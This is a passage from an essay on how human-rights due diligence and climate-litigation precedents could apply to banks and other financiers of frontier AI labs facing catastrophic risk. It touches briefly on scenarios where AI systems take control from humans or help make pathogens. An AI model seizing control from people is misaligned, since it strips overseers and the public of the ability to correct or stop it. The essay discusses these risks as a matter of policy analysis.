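In 2021, banks also launched the UN-backed Net-Zero Banking Alliance to bring the emissions from their loans and investments to net zero by 2050. It had nearly 150 members at its peak, according to AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025).

Members began leaving the Net-Zero Banking Alliance after Donald Trump won the US presidential election in November 2024. Some US lawmakers alleged that membership breached antitrust rules (Insurance Journal's *Net-Zero Banking Alliance Folds After Mass Exodus by Members* (2025)). American banks left first, followed by banks in Canada and elsewhere. On 3 October 2025 the remaining members voted to close the alliance. Its guidance on setting targets is still public for any bank to use.

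A similar alliance of asset managers suspended its work in January 2025, shortly after BlackRock left. It survived by lowering its standards. In October it stopped asking members to commit to net zero by 2050, according to Bloomberg's *Net Zero Group for Asset Managers Walks Back Membership Goals* (2025).

The climate alliance's closure shows that political pressure can break up a voluntary alliance without a court ruling. It does not show that the alliance broke the law, which was only alleged. An alliance of banks that lend to frontier labs would be exposed to the same pressure. The common testing standard suggested earlier would probably last longer, since the climate alliance's guidance has outlasted its membership.

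### How does AI risk differ from climate risk?

Four features of climate change make these cases possible, and each is missing or disputed for catastrophic AI risk.

| Feature | Climate change | Catastrophic AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| A measurable quantity | Tonnes of greenhouse gas | None; computing power is a poor substitute |
| An agreed target | The Paris Agreement's temperature limits | None; labs set their own thresholds |
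| Attribution science | Can estimate each emitter's contribution | No equivalent before a disaster |
| Harm already occurring | Yes | Smaller harms, but no catastrophe |

A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate whoever emits it, so a bank can add up tonnes from a steelmaker and an airline. Computing power is not a comparable measure of the risk from AI labs. Two labs can use the same number of processors and pose very different risks because only one has tested its safeguards. If a bank that supplied 2% of a lab's capital were held responsible for 2% of the computing that trained its models, the bank could reduce its measured responsibility by moving its money from a large, careful lab to a small, reckless one.

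In the Paris Agreement, governments agreed to keep warming well below 2°C and to try for 1.5°C. Scientists have calculated that a 50% chance of staying within 1.5°C requires a 43% cut in greenhouse gases by 2030, relative to 2019. Even with these figures, the appeal court could not decide on a percentage for Shell. Someone who sued a lab's bank would have no global figure to start from, because no treaty specifies how much risk of an AI catastrophe is acceptable. Many people would also say that no company should be allowed to choose that figure for everyone else.

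Scientists can estimate how much of the world's emissions came from a given country or company, but nobody can estimate one lab's share of responsibility for a future AI catastrophe. If investigators traced a pandemic to a single model, however, the lab could not argue that it was one contributor among millions. Its bank could still argue, as ING does, that other lenders would have replaced it. If the harm came from many labs racing to release models, responsibility would be about as hard to divide as it is for climate change.

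Milieudefensie can cite harm that has already occurred, including 400 additional deaths in the Netherlands during the July 2019 heatwave and more than €430 million of flood damage in Limburg. Someone suing over catastrophic AI risk could cite only warnings, test results and lesser incidents. This might not defeat the claim under the Dutch rule that Milieudefensie uses against ING, because that rule is about creating a danger. A bank that had read an AI lab's own warnings could hardly deny that it knew of the danger, or that it could have set conditions on its loan to the lab. The dispute would be over whether the danger was great enough, and AI researchers disagree about this far more than climate scientists disagree about whether emissions warm the planet.

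AI is easier for a bank to deal with than climate change, because a bank could set strict conditions for the few frontier labs without affecting its other clients. To address climate change, ING would have to change its dealings with steelmakers, airlines and homeowners.

### What carries over to AI?

Claimants have done better when they asked for a process than when they asked for a numerical target. The TotalEnergies judges ordered a better plan but no production cut, and the Dutch NCP got ING to measure and report before it had set most of its targets. The order that Shell cut emissions by 45% was overturned after three and a half years. This is encouraging for AI, where there are few numbers on which to base a target. A court could order a lender to obtain an independent evaluation before it pays for training a new model, and could check compliance without deciding how likely a catastrophe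 is.

*Disclosure* also carries over to AI, in a simpler form. A bank can publish how much it has lent to frontier labs, alongside the figures on safety checks suggested earlier, even though it cannot publish its share of AI risk. It should include the shares and bonds it underwrites for the labs. Milieudefensie complains that ING still does not report its *facilitated emissions*, which come from companies it helps to raise money in this way.

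Banks could adopt *sector policies* for frontier AI like those they have for coal, and would need to avoid the gaps in ING's oil and gas policy. ING said it would stop financing companies that only produce oil and gas, and stop making loans earmarked for new fields. But larger companies that also trade oil develop most of the new fields, and ING can still give them general loans and help them sell bonds. A policy that covered only independent AI labs would leave a similar gap, because large technology companies with many other businesses also train frontier models. A bank's policy should instead cover any borrower that trains such models, whatever the loan is for.

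Finally, *a company can have a duty without being the sole cause*. The Hague Court of Appeal held that Shell must reduce its emissions even though many others emit too, and the Paris judges took a similar view of TotalEnergies. The UN Guiding Principles already define contributing to a harm this way. Our bank could not excuse itself by saying that the lab had other lenders, or that other labs were taking the same risks.

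However, neither judgment was against a financier, and both companies sell the fuel that causes the emissions. A judge could accept everything the courts said about Shell and still decide that a lender is too far removed from the harm. The ING case will test that point.

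## Do future generations have rights that financiers must respect?

Climate lawsuits often invoke people who are not yet born, and an AI catastrophe could affect them too. A bank that follows the UN Guiding Principles has to ask whose rights its loan might harm, but the Principles never mention future generations, so the bank gets no guidance on whether to include someone who will be born in 2090. In 2023 a group of human-rights experts argued that banks should consider the rights of future generations.

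### The Maastricht Principles

*Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations* (Liebenberg, Khalfan and colleagues, 2023) sets out 36 principles developed over almost six years. The seven drafters included law professors, campaigners and former UN human-rights experts. Fifty-eight people, some of them drafters, endorsed the text in a personal capacity, including a former UN High Commissioner for Human Rights and current and former members of the UN working group on business and human rights. The drafters also credit contributions from civil society groups, Indigenous peoples and social movements, but mention no companies.

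No government has to follow the Maastricht Principles, which Maastricht University classes as an expert opinion. The drafters wanted both to clarify existing law and to develop it, but they did not mark which provisions clarify it and which develop it. A bank's lawyer can therefore treat the text as a serious argument about the law, but not as binding law.

The Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations define future generations as those "that do not yet exist but will exist" and will inherit the Earth. The definition excludes living children, who already have rights of their own, but the Principles give children a special say in decisions about long-term risks. Their main legal argument is that no human-rights treaty limits rights to people alive today. That argument is rather weak on its own, because governments may never have considered the question when they signed.

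Under the Maastricht Principles, states must protect future generations from substantial risks created by businesses. This includes regulating companies whose conduct, at home or abroad, will foreseeably impair future people's rights. States must also regulate, and where appropriate prohibit, research that poses a substantial and foreseeable risk to those rights. They must not contribute to such risks themselves, so a government whose investment fund buys shares in a frontier lab would need to examine whether that investment contributes to them.

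The Maastricht Principles take most of their provisions on companies from the UN Guiding Principles: a policy commitment, due diligence on all business relationships, and remedy. Under the UN text, companies should not cause or contribute to harm "through their own activities", which the Thun Group of banks took to exclude what its members' clients did. Maastricht Principle 25 instead uses the wording "through their activities, products or services". A loan is one of a bank's products, so the Thun Group's narrow reading would be very hard to defend under Principle 25.

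The drafters also want companies that breach these duties to be held responsible under international law. *Commentary to the Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations* (Basson, Liebenberg and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies must already treat the duty as legally binding, because states have to ensure that companies respect rights. But even if a state has a duty to pass a law, that law does not bind companies until the state passes it. In a case the commentary itself cites, a company dumped toxic waste in Côte d'Ivoire, and the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights held the state directly responsible and the company only indirectly.

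### AI and the burden of proof

One of the drafters' examples of how a state can violate future people's rights is developing or using AI systems that threaten those rights. Discussing this example, Basson and colleagues write that some forms of AI development "may pose serious threats to human existence". They then discuss discrimination, unemployment, surveillance and the need for international regulation, but do not consider AI developers' lenders and suppliers.

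Maastricht Principle 9 is more useful for catastrophic AI risk, although it does not mention AI. States must take all reasonable steps to prevent harm when there are reasonable grounds for concern that conduct may violate future people's rights. The burden of proof lies with whoever wants to go ahead, and it grows with the scale, scope and irremediability of the threat, which are also the three components of severity in the UN Guiding Principles. A lab whose model might cause a society-wide catastrophe would therefore bear the heaviest burden, and a bank could no longer use critics' failure to prove the risk as a reason to dismiss it.

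A sceptic could still point out that the text counts future people as victims only if they face a "substantial and reasonably foreseeable risk", and that Basson and colleagues exclude merely hypothetical harm. The risk from our pathogen would probably qualify, since labs already check whether their models could help make one. Loss of human control is harder to classify because experts disagree about whether the danger is real.

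*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law article, argues that such disagreement is a reason for precaution. The precautionary principle comes from environmental law. In its best-known version, from the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The article argues that the principle now extends to dangerous technologies in general, including AI, but acknowledges that other scholars confine it to the environment. It also cites the law professor Cass Sunstein's objection that the principle can be paralysing, because both acting and not acting carry risks. This objection applies more strongly to the Maastricht version. Basson and colleagues reject any cost test where human rights are at stake, and nobody can prove a frontier model safe, so on a strict reading a bank could never lend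 to a lab.

Very little writing applies the Maastricht Principles to AI. OpenGlobalRights' *The Maastricht Principles* lists AI among the threats to humanity's future. Sulyok's *Transforming the Rule of Law* does too, but it analyzes future generations' legal claims only in relation to the environment. Applying the Principles to a lab's bank or chipmaker is therefore an extrapolation.

### What governments agreed to in 2024

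World leaders adopted the United Nations' *Declaration on Future Generations* at a summit in September 2024. It defines future generations almost exactly as the Maastricht Principles do, but refers throughout to their "needs and interests" and never to their rights. It calls for respect for human rights "for all", and mentions the rights of women, girls and Indigenous peoples, but does not specify whether "all" includes people not yet born.

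Governments also weakened the wording during the negotiations. In the United Nations' *Zero Draft of the Declaration on Future Generations* (2024), from March, they reaffirmed their "obligations to future generations". The United Nations' *REV1 Declaration on Future Generations* (2024) kept the word "obligations", but its *REV2 Declaration on Future Generations* (2024) replaced it with "pledge", which remained in the final text.

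The declaration commits governments to reducing the risks of new technologies, but it does not mention AI or give lenders and investors any duties. The General Assembly will review progress in its 83rd session, which begins in 2028. A bank that wanted to ignore future people could fairly point out that governments considered the subject and did not give them rights.

### Can someone who does not exist have rights?

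Wilfred Beckerman and Joanna Pasek argue in *Justice, Posterity, and the Environment* (2001) that future people have no rights, because to have a right is to have something, and people who do not exist cannot have anything. They still think we have moral obligations to take future people's interests into account.

Suppose a criminal steals a lab's model in 2027, and someone uses it in 2045 to make a pathogen that kills a ten-year-old. The child did not exist in 2027, but she had a right to life in 2045. We can say that the lab's poor security helped to violate that right without believing she had rights before she was born. The philosopher Joel Feinberg made a similar point in "The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations" (1974). He argued that we do not know who future people will be, but we know they will have interests we can harm. On this view, a lab and its backers owe a duty to whoever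 will exist.

Enforcing such a duty is a separate problem. *Governing the Rule Space* (2026), a paper on quantum technology, asks whether anyone can enforce future people's rights today, or whether those people will have rights only to the resources that exist in their own time. Rights limited to those resources would protect them very little if a catastrophe had already destroyed the resources. The Maastricht drafters want representatives to be able to sue now, but in 1982 the UN Human Rights Committee left open whether anyone may complain on future generations' behalf.

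### The non-identity problem

Derek Parfit described a deeper difficulty in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Each of us grew from a particular egg and sperm. If our parents had conceived a few months later, they would have had a different child. Major policies and technologies affect whom people meet and when they have children, so they also affect who is born. Parfit asked how many of us would exist if nobody had invented railways and cars. After a few centuries, two policies could lead to populations with no members in common.

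In one of his examples, a community chooses a cheap energy policy that involves burying nuclear waste. Centuries later an earthquake releases radiation and kills thousands of people, whose lives until then were worth living. Under the safer policy, those people would never have been born. The risky policy therefore did not make them worse off than they would otherwise have been, so it is hard to say whom it harmed.

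A loan could also affect who is born. Suppose a bank lends to an AI lab without asking for safety tests, the lab releases its model a year earlier, and the model changes where millions of people live and work. In 2200, a flaw that the tests would have caught leads to a disaster. If the bank had insisted on testing, the victims would probably never have existed. Parfit thought such choices were still wrong, but that the reason could not be that they made particular people worse off.

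Basson and colleagues cite Parfit but answer a different objection, that we cannot identify future people. They reply that we can still specify groups, such as the residents of Mumbai at the end of 2180. This is true but does not help with Parfit's problem, because the bank's choice may determine who those residents are.

James Woodward gave a better answer in "The Non-Identity Problem" (1986), arguing that an act can violate someone's rights without leaving them worse off overall. In his example, an airline refuses to sell a man a ticket because of his race, and the plane then crashes. The refusal saved his life, but it still violated his rights. By the same reasoning, the people who die in 2200 have a right to life, and whoever negligently caused their deaths may have violated it, even if the victims owe their existence to the same decision.

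Parfit's problem affects how to read the UN standards, which define an adverse impact as one that "removes or reduces" a person's ability to enjoy a human right. If "reduces" means leaving the person with less than they would otherwise have had, the problem could excuse almost any harm in the distant future. If it means leaving them with less than the right guarantees, the problem largely disappears. The second reading is better, since a company should not be free to poison people just because they would not exist without its factory.

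### Who is wronged by extinction?

Woodward's answer requires a victim, and if everyone dies, there will be no later generations whose rights anyone could violate. The generations that would otherwise have been born also fall outside the Maastricht definition, which requires that they "will exist".

Treating extinction as a risk does not solve this problem. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing extinction. If humanity survives, future people are born and extinction has not harmed them. If humanity goes extinct, they are never born, so extinction harms no future person in either case.

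Oddly, a disaster that killed 90% of humanity and left the survivors' descendants in misery would then violate future people's rights, while one that killed everybody would not. Parfit ranked the two kinds of disaster the other way round. He compared peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than that between peace and the first war, because only the war that kills everyone would end human history.

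A right to be born would provide the missing victims, but it would also imply that couples who choose to have no children might be violating somebody's rights. The Maastricht Principles expressly recognise no obligation to give birth. Feinberg thought that if all human beings voluntarily stopped having children, it would be a tragedy but would violate no one's rights.

Human extinction caused by AI would kill about 8 billion living people against their will, and each of them has a right to life. Some of today's children could live into the 2110s, and financiers already owe them respect for the rights they will have as adults. Parfit's non-identity problem doesn't arise for these children because they already exist. For most purposes, the rights of living people are enough to make extinction the most severe impact a financier could be involved in.

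The rights of people alive today do not explain why the loss of everyone who might have lived later matters. Samuel Scheffler suggests part of an answer in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013). He argues that much of what living people do, such as looking for a cure for cancer, would lose its point if humanity were about to end. Others appeal to duties that do not rest on rights. The Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations describe each generation as a trustee of the Earth, and a trustee can fail in its duty even if the beneficiaries never exist. But due diligence under the UN Guiding Principles concerns human rights, so a bank that accepted such a duty would have to add it to its own policy.

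### What would change in a financier's due diligence?

Recognizing such rights would change the ranking of risks little, because a society-wide catastrophe already comes first on severity. But the bank would have to look further ahead, since a five-year loan can pay for a model whose effects last for generations. It could ask the lab which effects would be irreversible. If the lab lets anyone download the model, for example, it can't recall the copies. *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework* (2022), a proposed method for assessing AI systems, counts effects that last more than 60 years as a major risk factor. It rates effects of 20 to 60 years the same, so reaching people not yet born adds nothing to the score.

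The bank would also have to stop discounting future lives, which the Maastricht Principles treat as discrimination. Banks discount future money because a dollar today is worth more than a dollar next year. If the bank applied a 3% annual rate to deaths, one death today would count as much as 19 deaths a century from now.

Due diligence would need someone to speak for future people. Basson and colleagues want companies to consult representatives of future generations, and point to Wales, where a commissioner monitors how public bodies treat those generations. A bank could pay an independent adviser to argue for people born after an AI lab has repaid its loan. The adviser would have no mandate from them, but might notice risks that a loan officer has no reason to consider.

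The question matters most when living people stand to gain from a risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that releasing a medical model early would save 100 million people now alive but add 1% to the chance of extinction. One per cent of 8 billion is 80 million expected deaths, so the release looks worthwhile if we count only the living and add up lives. Basson and colleagues cite a UN projection of more than 10 billion further births this century. Counting those lives too raises the expected loss to at least 180 million, and the release looks like a mistake. Human-rights standards do not allow a company to trade lives like this, but a bank asked to finance the release would still have to decide whether those 10 billion people matter. Appealing to their rights would not settle this, because they would never exist if humanity went extinct.

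## Do human-rights standards work for risks that everyone bears?

Catastrophic AI risk is hard to fit into human-rights due diligence, even if a bank counts only people who are already alive. The UN and OECD standards work best when a company can identify the people it might harm, consult them, and compensate them if they are harmed. A lab whose model might cause a pandemic endangers about 8 billion people at once and may never harm any of them. *Human Rights and Legitimate Governance of Existential and Global Catastrophic Risks* (2018), a book chapter on whether human-rights norms should govern such dangers, points out that when technology creates a risk, humans are fully responsible for any damage. That is a good reason to hold somebody responsible, but it leaves open whether these standards can be used to do so.

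### Is a risk already an adverse impact?

Suppose our lab releases a model with weak safeguards and withdraws it a year later, and nobody has used it to make a pathogen. The lab could say that it harmed no one, so it has nothing to answer for.

This defence mostly fails, because the standards cover potential impacts as well as actual ones. A critic can fault the lab and its backers for not trying to prevent the harm while the model was available, even though no harm occurred. *Any Act, Any Harm, To Anyone* (Birchall, 2019) argues that potential impacts reverse the usual demand for proof. In a lawsuit, a victim has to show that a particular company wronged her, whereas under the UN Guiding Principles the company has to ask whether its conduct might harm anybody, anywhere. A bank should therefore consider the potential victims of a pandemic even if it can't identify them.

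Companies owe remediation only for actual impacts, so the distinction between potential and actual impacts still matters. If exposing people to a risk were an actual impact, the lab would have owed remediation to everyone on Earth as soon as it released the model.

The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 36*, adopted in 2018, gives this idea some support. The committee consists of independent experts who monitor the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, and the comment sets out how they interpret the right to life. They say that states must protect people from reasonably foreseeable threats to life, including threats from companies, and that a state may violate the right even if nobody dies. One case they cite is that of Rodger Chongwe, a Zambian opposition politician whom the police shot and wounded.

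However, the comment is about what states must do, and Chongwe was an individual who had been shot. When a state wants to deport someone, the committee requires the risk to that person's life to be "personal in nature", and accepts general conditions in the destination country as sufficient only in the most extreme cases. A risk spread evenly over humanity is about as impersonal as a risk can be, but it may also be extreme enough to meet that exception. The comment doesn't settle whether exposure alone would violate anyone's rights.

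It seems better to treat the risk as a potential impact. If we valued a one-in-a-million chance of death at $1 per person, the lab would owe $8 billion, but each person would receive only $1. Fixing the lab's safeguards would help the people at risk much more.

### One in a million

Under Principle 24 a company ranks impacts by severity. The OECD adds likelihood, and so does *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI* (2025), a proposed method for evaluating AI models. The obvious way to combine the two is to multiply them. A one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people then equals 8,000 expected deaths:

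8,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 8,000

Suppose our bank also finances a mine with a waste dam. The dam has a 10% chance of bursting, which would kill 300 people, so the expected number of deaths is 30. The table shows which client the bank should deal with first.

| Chance that the lab's model kills everyone | Expected deaths | First priority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 80 million | Lab |
| 1 in 1 million | 8,000 | Lab |
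| 1 in 1 billion | 8 | Mine |

The two risks are equal when the chance of extinction is about 1 in 267 million. Nobody can estimate the danger from AI that precisely. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* cites a 2022 survey in which more than a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. That is evidence that the danger is foreseeable, but it doesn't give a probability. The OECD illustrates likelihood with repeated reports of misuse of similar systems, and with a chatbot that 20% of its users say has shared violent content. Both examples rely on past events, so they are little help in judging the likelihood of something that has never happened.

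The result therefore depends on who chooses the probability. A sceptical risk officer can choose one in a billion and inspect the dam first, while a worried one can choose one in a million and put off the inspection, even though villagers live below the dam.

Principle 24 ignores likelihood, which creates a different problem. Any scenario that ends in extinction would outrank the dam, even an implausible one involving a factory's scheduling software.

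A more workable approach is to use likelihood as an entry test. The UN Human Rights Committee limits the state's duty to reasonably foreseeable threats, and a bank could similarly ask whether there is credible evidence of a way the harm could happen. The risk that a model helps someone develop a pathogen, which labs already test for, would pass this test, but the biscuit factory would not. The bank would then rank the risks that pass by severity. Principle 24 doesn't spell out such a test, but the test is a natural way to read the word "potential".

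Experts would still disagree about whether loss of human control passes, but they would argue about evidence rather than how small a probability to assign it. The order also matters less if the first steps take little effort. The bank can ask the mine for an engineer's report and the lab for an evaluator's report in the same week.

### How can a company consult humanity?

The OECD defines stakeholders as people or groups whose rights or interests a company's work on AI could affect, and wants companies to hear from them before making major decisions. It advises companies to start with those most likely to be affected or most vulnerable. Companies can follow that advice for some catastrophes, such as a pandemic, which would probably be worse for people without hospitals, but not for extinction, which would affect everyone equally.

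When direct consultation is impossible, the usual proxies include independent experts and civil society groups. Consulting them is quick and cheap, and a lab can show them confidential test results, but they may not be representative. *Democratising Risk* describes the study of existential risk as a relatively small field that has attracted hundreds of millions of dollars in philanthropic funding and influenced UN reports. An adviser from that field could tell our bank a lot about pathogens, but not whether a farmer in Bangladesh would accept the danger in return for better medicine.

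A citizens' assembly could consult the public about risks that everyone bears. Its organisers choose ordinary people by lottery, give them time and evidence, and ask them for recommendations. In 2021 a Global Assembly did this for climate change with 100 people from around the world, each representing about 80 million others. An assembly takes months, so it can't examine every loan, and nobody has to follow its advice. It is better suited to a general question, such as what a lab should have to demonstrate before it releases a model. Banks could pay for one assembly on that question and each use its recommendations when dealing with frontier labs.

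Unlike the other two, elected governments have the authority to make a lab obey. But each government answers to its own voters. The United States has about 4% of the world's population, and many of the other 96% did not elect their own governments either. The UN Human Rights Committee partly addresses this by requiring states to consider the foreseeable effects that companies on their territory have on lives abroad, though foreigners can't vote out a government that fails to do so. A government may also want the lab to hurry, for military or economic reasons.

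For a single loan, our bank can realistically consult only proxies. It should choose some who disagree with each other, and some from countries where the lab has no office.

None of these methods produces consent. Unlike a villager who might move away from a dam, someone who objects to the risk can't escape it. But the standards generally require consultation rather than unanimous agreement. It is hard to see how they could require unanimity, because if everyone had a veto over shared risks, one person could stop all air travel.

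### What is remediation worth after a catastrophe?

Van Ho (2021), in *Defining the Relationships*, finds confusion and uncertainty about the three tiers (causing a harm, contributing to it, and being linked to it) and proposes a new system for interpreting them. What victims can claim depends on whether a company contributed to the harm or was only linked to it. Human extinction would leave nobody to make a claim, so a bank would face the same consequences whether or not it had contributed.

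Even a catastrophe with many survivors would make the difference smaller. At $1 million per death, a pandemic that killed 50 million people would lead to claims of $50 trillion, far more than any lab or bank could pay. If AI systems had taken control from humans, the survivors might also have no independent court to hear their claims.

But the duty to stop contributing applies before the catastrophe, when stopping can still help. Our bank should refuse a loan that would make it a contributor, whether or not anyone could sue it afterwards.

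Shift's *Access to Remedy*, a page where the nonprofit reproduces the UN text and commentary, also lists preventing harm as a form of remedy, for example through injunctions. This is most useful after a smaller incident. If a lab's model had helped someone make a pathogen that infected ten people, those people could demand a change in the safeguards, and everyone else would benefit. It is less clear who could demand such a change when a danger has not yet harmed anyone.

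### Forty lenders, each with a small share

Suppose 40 banks share the lab's $4 billion loan, each lending $100 million. If any one of them had dropped out, the others could easily have covered its share. Each bank can therefore say that it made no difference and did not make the substantial contribution that the OECD standard requires, even though the banks together paid to train the model.

Derek Parfit discussed a version of this problem in *Reasons and Persons*. A thousand torturers each press a button that increases each of a thousand victims' pain by an amount too small to notice, and together they cause agony. Parfit thought each torturer acts wrongly because of what they all do together.

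Birchall finds a similar idea behind the UN Guiding Principles. He reports that John Ruggie drew on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who argued that everyone whose actions help sustain an unjust system shares responsibility for changing it. On this view, each of the 40 banks has some responsibility, and so do the backers of other labs if competition makes all the labs careless.

A drawback of this approach is that it is vague. Another legal scholar, Surya Deva, objects that "impact" is a broader idea than a violation, and so broad that it is indeterminate and devalues human rights. Birchall concedes that his broad reading would be too onerous as binding law, but defends it as a way for people to argue publicly about harm that the law ignores. In *The Consequentialism of the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2019), Birchall also accepts that it can be hard to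 prove a link between a company's actions and the outcome. Proving such a link would be very hard with 40 lenders and several competing labs.

The banks' defence still has two weaknesses. The first is that a small share of an enormous harm may still be large. If the model has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, a fortieth of the expected deaths is 200. The OECD's test of a substantial contribution concerns how far a company increased the risk, so this argument works only if the size of the harm also counts. That seems reasonable, since few people would call raising the risk of a war by 1% trivial.

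The second weakness concerns banks that choose to have little influence. Shift's *Business relationships with limited influence to address risk to people* suggests that a company may contribute to harm by omission if it takes on a role with little control even though the harm was foreseeable. If one of the 40 banks knew what the money was for and still joined the loan with no right to see safety reports and no say over the terms, it could not easily defend itself by saying it had no influence.

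If these arguments fail, all 40 banks are still linked to the harm and should use their leverage together. But none of them would have to stop lending, which is a serious gap for a risk on this scale.

### Can benefits to some people justify a risk to everyone?

The United Nations says in its commentary to Principle 11 that a company can't offset a failure to respect human rights by supporting them elsewhere. A mining company that poisons one village can't make up for it by building a school in another. Birchall calls the UN approach a "negative" form of consequentialism, meaning it judges a company's acts by the harm they do rather than by their net effect.

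Taken literally, this would rule out many widely accepted activities, such as making vaccines and driving ambulances, which occasionally kill people. The UN Human Rights Committee accepts that states may allow activities that can cause deaths, such as giving patients new drugs, if the law regulates them and provides effective safeguards. It forbids arbitrary deprivation of life, and judges what is arbitrary partly by whether the conduct was reasonable, necessary and proportionate. The OECD also lets companies consider the benefits of an AI system when they choose how to reduce its risks.

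Suppose our lab's new model would save a million lives over ten years through better medicine, but has a 1-in-100,000 chance of killing everyone. The expected loss is 80,000 lives, far fewer than the model would save, so releasing it looks worthwhile. Unlike at the mine, many of the people who bear the risk would also benefit. An average person's chance of being saved is 1 in 8,000, much higher than the 1-in-100,000 chance of being killed, so that person might reasonably accept the risk.

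But few people are average. Someone with no access to a hospital would bear the full risk and gain almost nothing. This is closer to the case of the two villages, and adding up lives doesn't answer that person's complaint.

The calculation also assumes that the lab must choose between releasing the model now and never releasing it. Suppose three more months of testing would halve the risk. The delay would lead to about 25,000 deaths and prevent an expected 40,000, so even someone willing to trade some lives for others should want the lab to wait. With different numbers, the delay could lead to more deaths than it prevented, and human-rights standards don't give a precise answer for that case. They do require the lab to show that it looked for a safer way to get the same benefits. A bank can ask for this without deciding how many lives saved would justify a given risk of extinction.

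### What could other forms of governance add?

Due diligence leaves each company to judge how much risk is too much. The United Nations meant it to work alongside other measures. Under the UN text reproduced by Shift, states should consider a "smart mix" of national and international, mandatory and voluntary measures. The table compares four possible additions to due diligence.

| Measure | What it adds | Main weakness for catastrophic AI risk |
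|---|---|---|
| Licensing | A refusal that binds the lab, whoever finances it | Covers only one country, unless others join |
| Compulsory insurance | A price for risk, and money for victims | The insurer's interest ends at the limit of the policy |
| Liability | Compensation that courts can enforce | The lab can't lose more than it owns |
| Precautionary principle | A rule about who must prove what | Does not settle how much proof is enough |

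*Licensing* deals with the problem of replacement lenders, because a lab that is refused a licence to train or release a model can't get around the refusal by borrowing elsewhere. The UN Human Rights Committee already takes a similar approach to weapons. It says states should not develop autonomous weapons or put them into operation until it has been established that their use conforms with the right to life. It also says states must take all necessary measures to keep weapons of mass destruction away from private groups, which comes close to describing our pathogen. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* argues more broadly that the right to life obliges states to regulate AI because of the possibility of extinction.

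A licensing agency could still make mistakes or give in to political pressure. A lab could also move abroad, though an international agreement would help with that. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a conditional treaty and reports that many researchers consider existing international efforts insufficient.

*Compulsory insurance* would make the lab pay for risk before anything goes wrong. If an insurer covered damage of up to $10 billion and thought there was a 1% chance each year of a claim that large, it would charge at least $100 million a year. It might offer a discount for independent testing, which would give the lab a financial reason to be careful. But the insurer would have no past catastrophes to base the premium on. It would also lose $10 billion whether the damage came to $10 billion or $10 trillion, so it would have no financial reason to care about the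 difference.

Liability has a similar limit. A lab worth $100 billion loses everything in a $100 billion disaster and can't lose any more in a larger one. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil suggests that courts could award punitive damages for smaller accidents that might easily have been catastrophes. The lab would then pay for the larger risk while it and the courts still existed. This depends on smaller accidents happening first. Extreme AI risks may be too irreversible for anyone to learn from failure, according to a report summarised in Founding Fuel's *Why AI Needs a New Safety Architecture* (2026).

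The *precautionary principle*, discussed in connection with future generations, would help a bank that has a credible warning of harm but no reliable estimate of its probability. If the principle put the burden of proof on the lab, someone would still have to set a standard that a careful lab could meet.

A licence would be the most useful of the four, because it doesn't depend on a past accident or on the lab's ability to pay. But financiers and suppliers can start due diligence without waiting for a legislature, and can apply it to labs in any country. Due diligence may also produce some of the evidence a licensing agency would need.

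### Does attention to catastrophe come at the expense of present harms?

Critics have long complained that talk of extinction draws attention away from people AI is harming now. When an open letter in 2023 called for a six-month pause in AI development, Timnit Gebru and other researchers replied that it neglected existing harms, such as the exploitation of workers, in favour of imagined ones. Companies may also find it convenient to discuss a hypothetical disaster instead of how they treat the people who label their data.

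Some evidence suggests that warnings of AI catastrophe do not distract the public from present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which remained their greater concern.

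Unlike the public, a bank's human-rights team has a fixed number of hours to divide among risks. If it ranks them by severity, extinction will always come first, and the work of preventing it will never be finished. The OECD expects companies to move on to less significant impacts once they have dealt with the most significant ones, but a team that can never finish with extinction might never get to the harms that data labellers face.

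The same measures often address both harms to particular people and risks that everyone bears. The OECD notes that some risks are closely linked to others or may enable them. A lab that can't stop its chatbot from encouraging self-harm may also struggle to stop it from explaining how to make a pathogen. A duty to report incidents, a channel for employees' concerns and access for outside evaluators would help with both.

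Some present harms have no such connection. Better pay and counselling for data labellers would do little to prevent a pandemic, so a bank that looked only for shared solutions would miss the labellers' problems. But a large bank usually has the resources to ask a lab about both its labellers and its pathogen tests. It should set aside some of its team's time in advance for harms like these. The labellers can tell the bank what is wrong and, within a few months, whether anything has improved.
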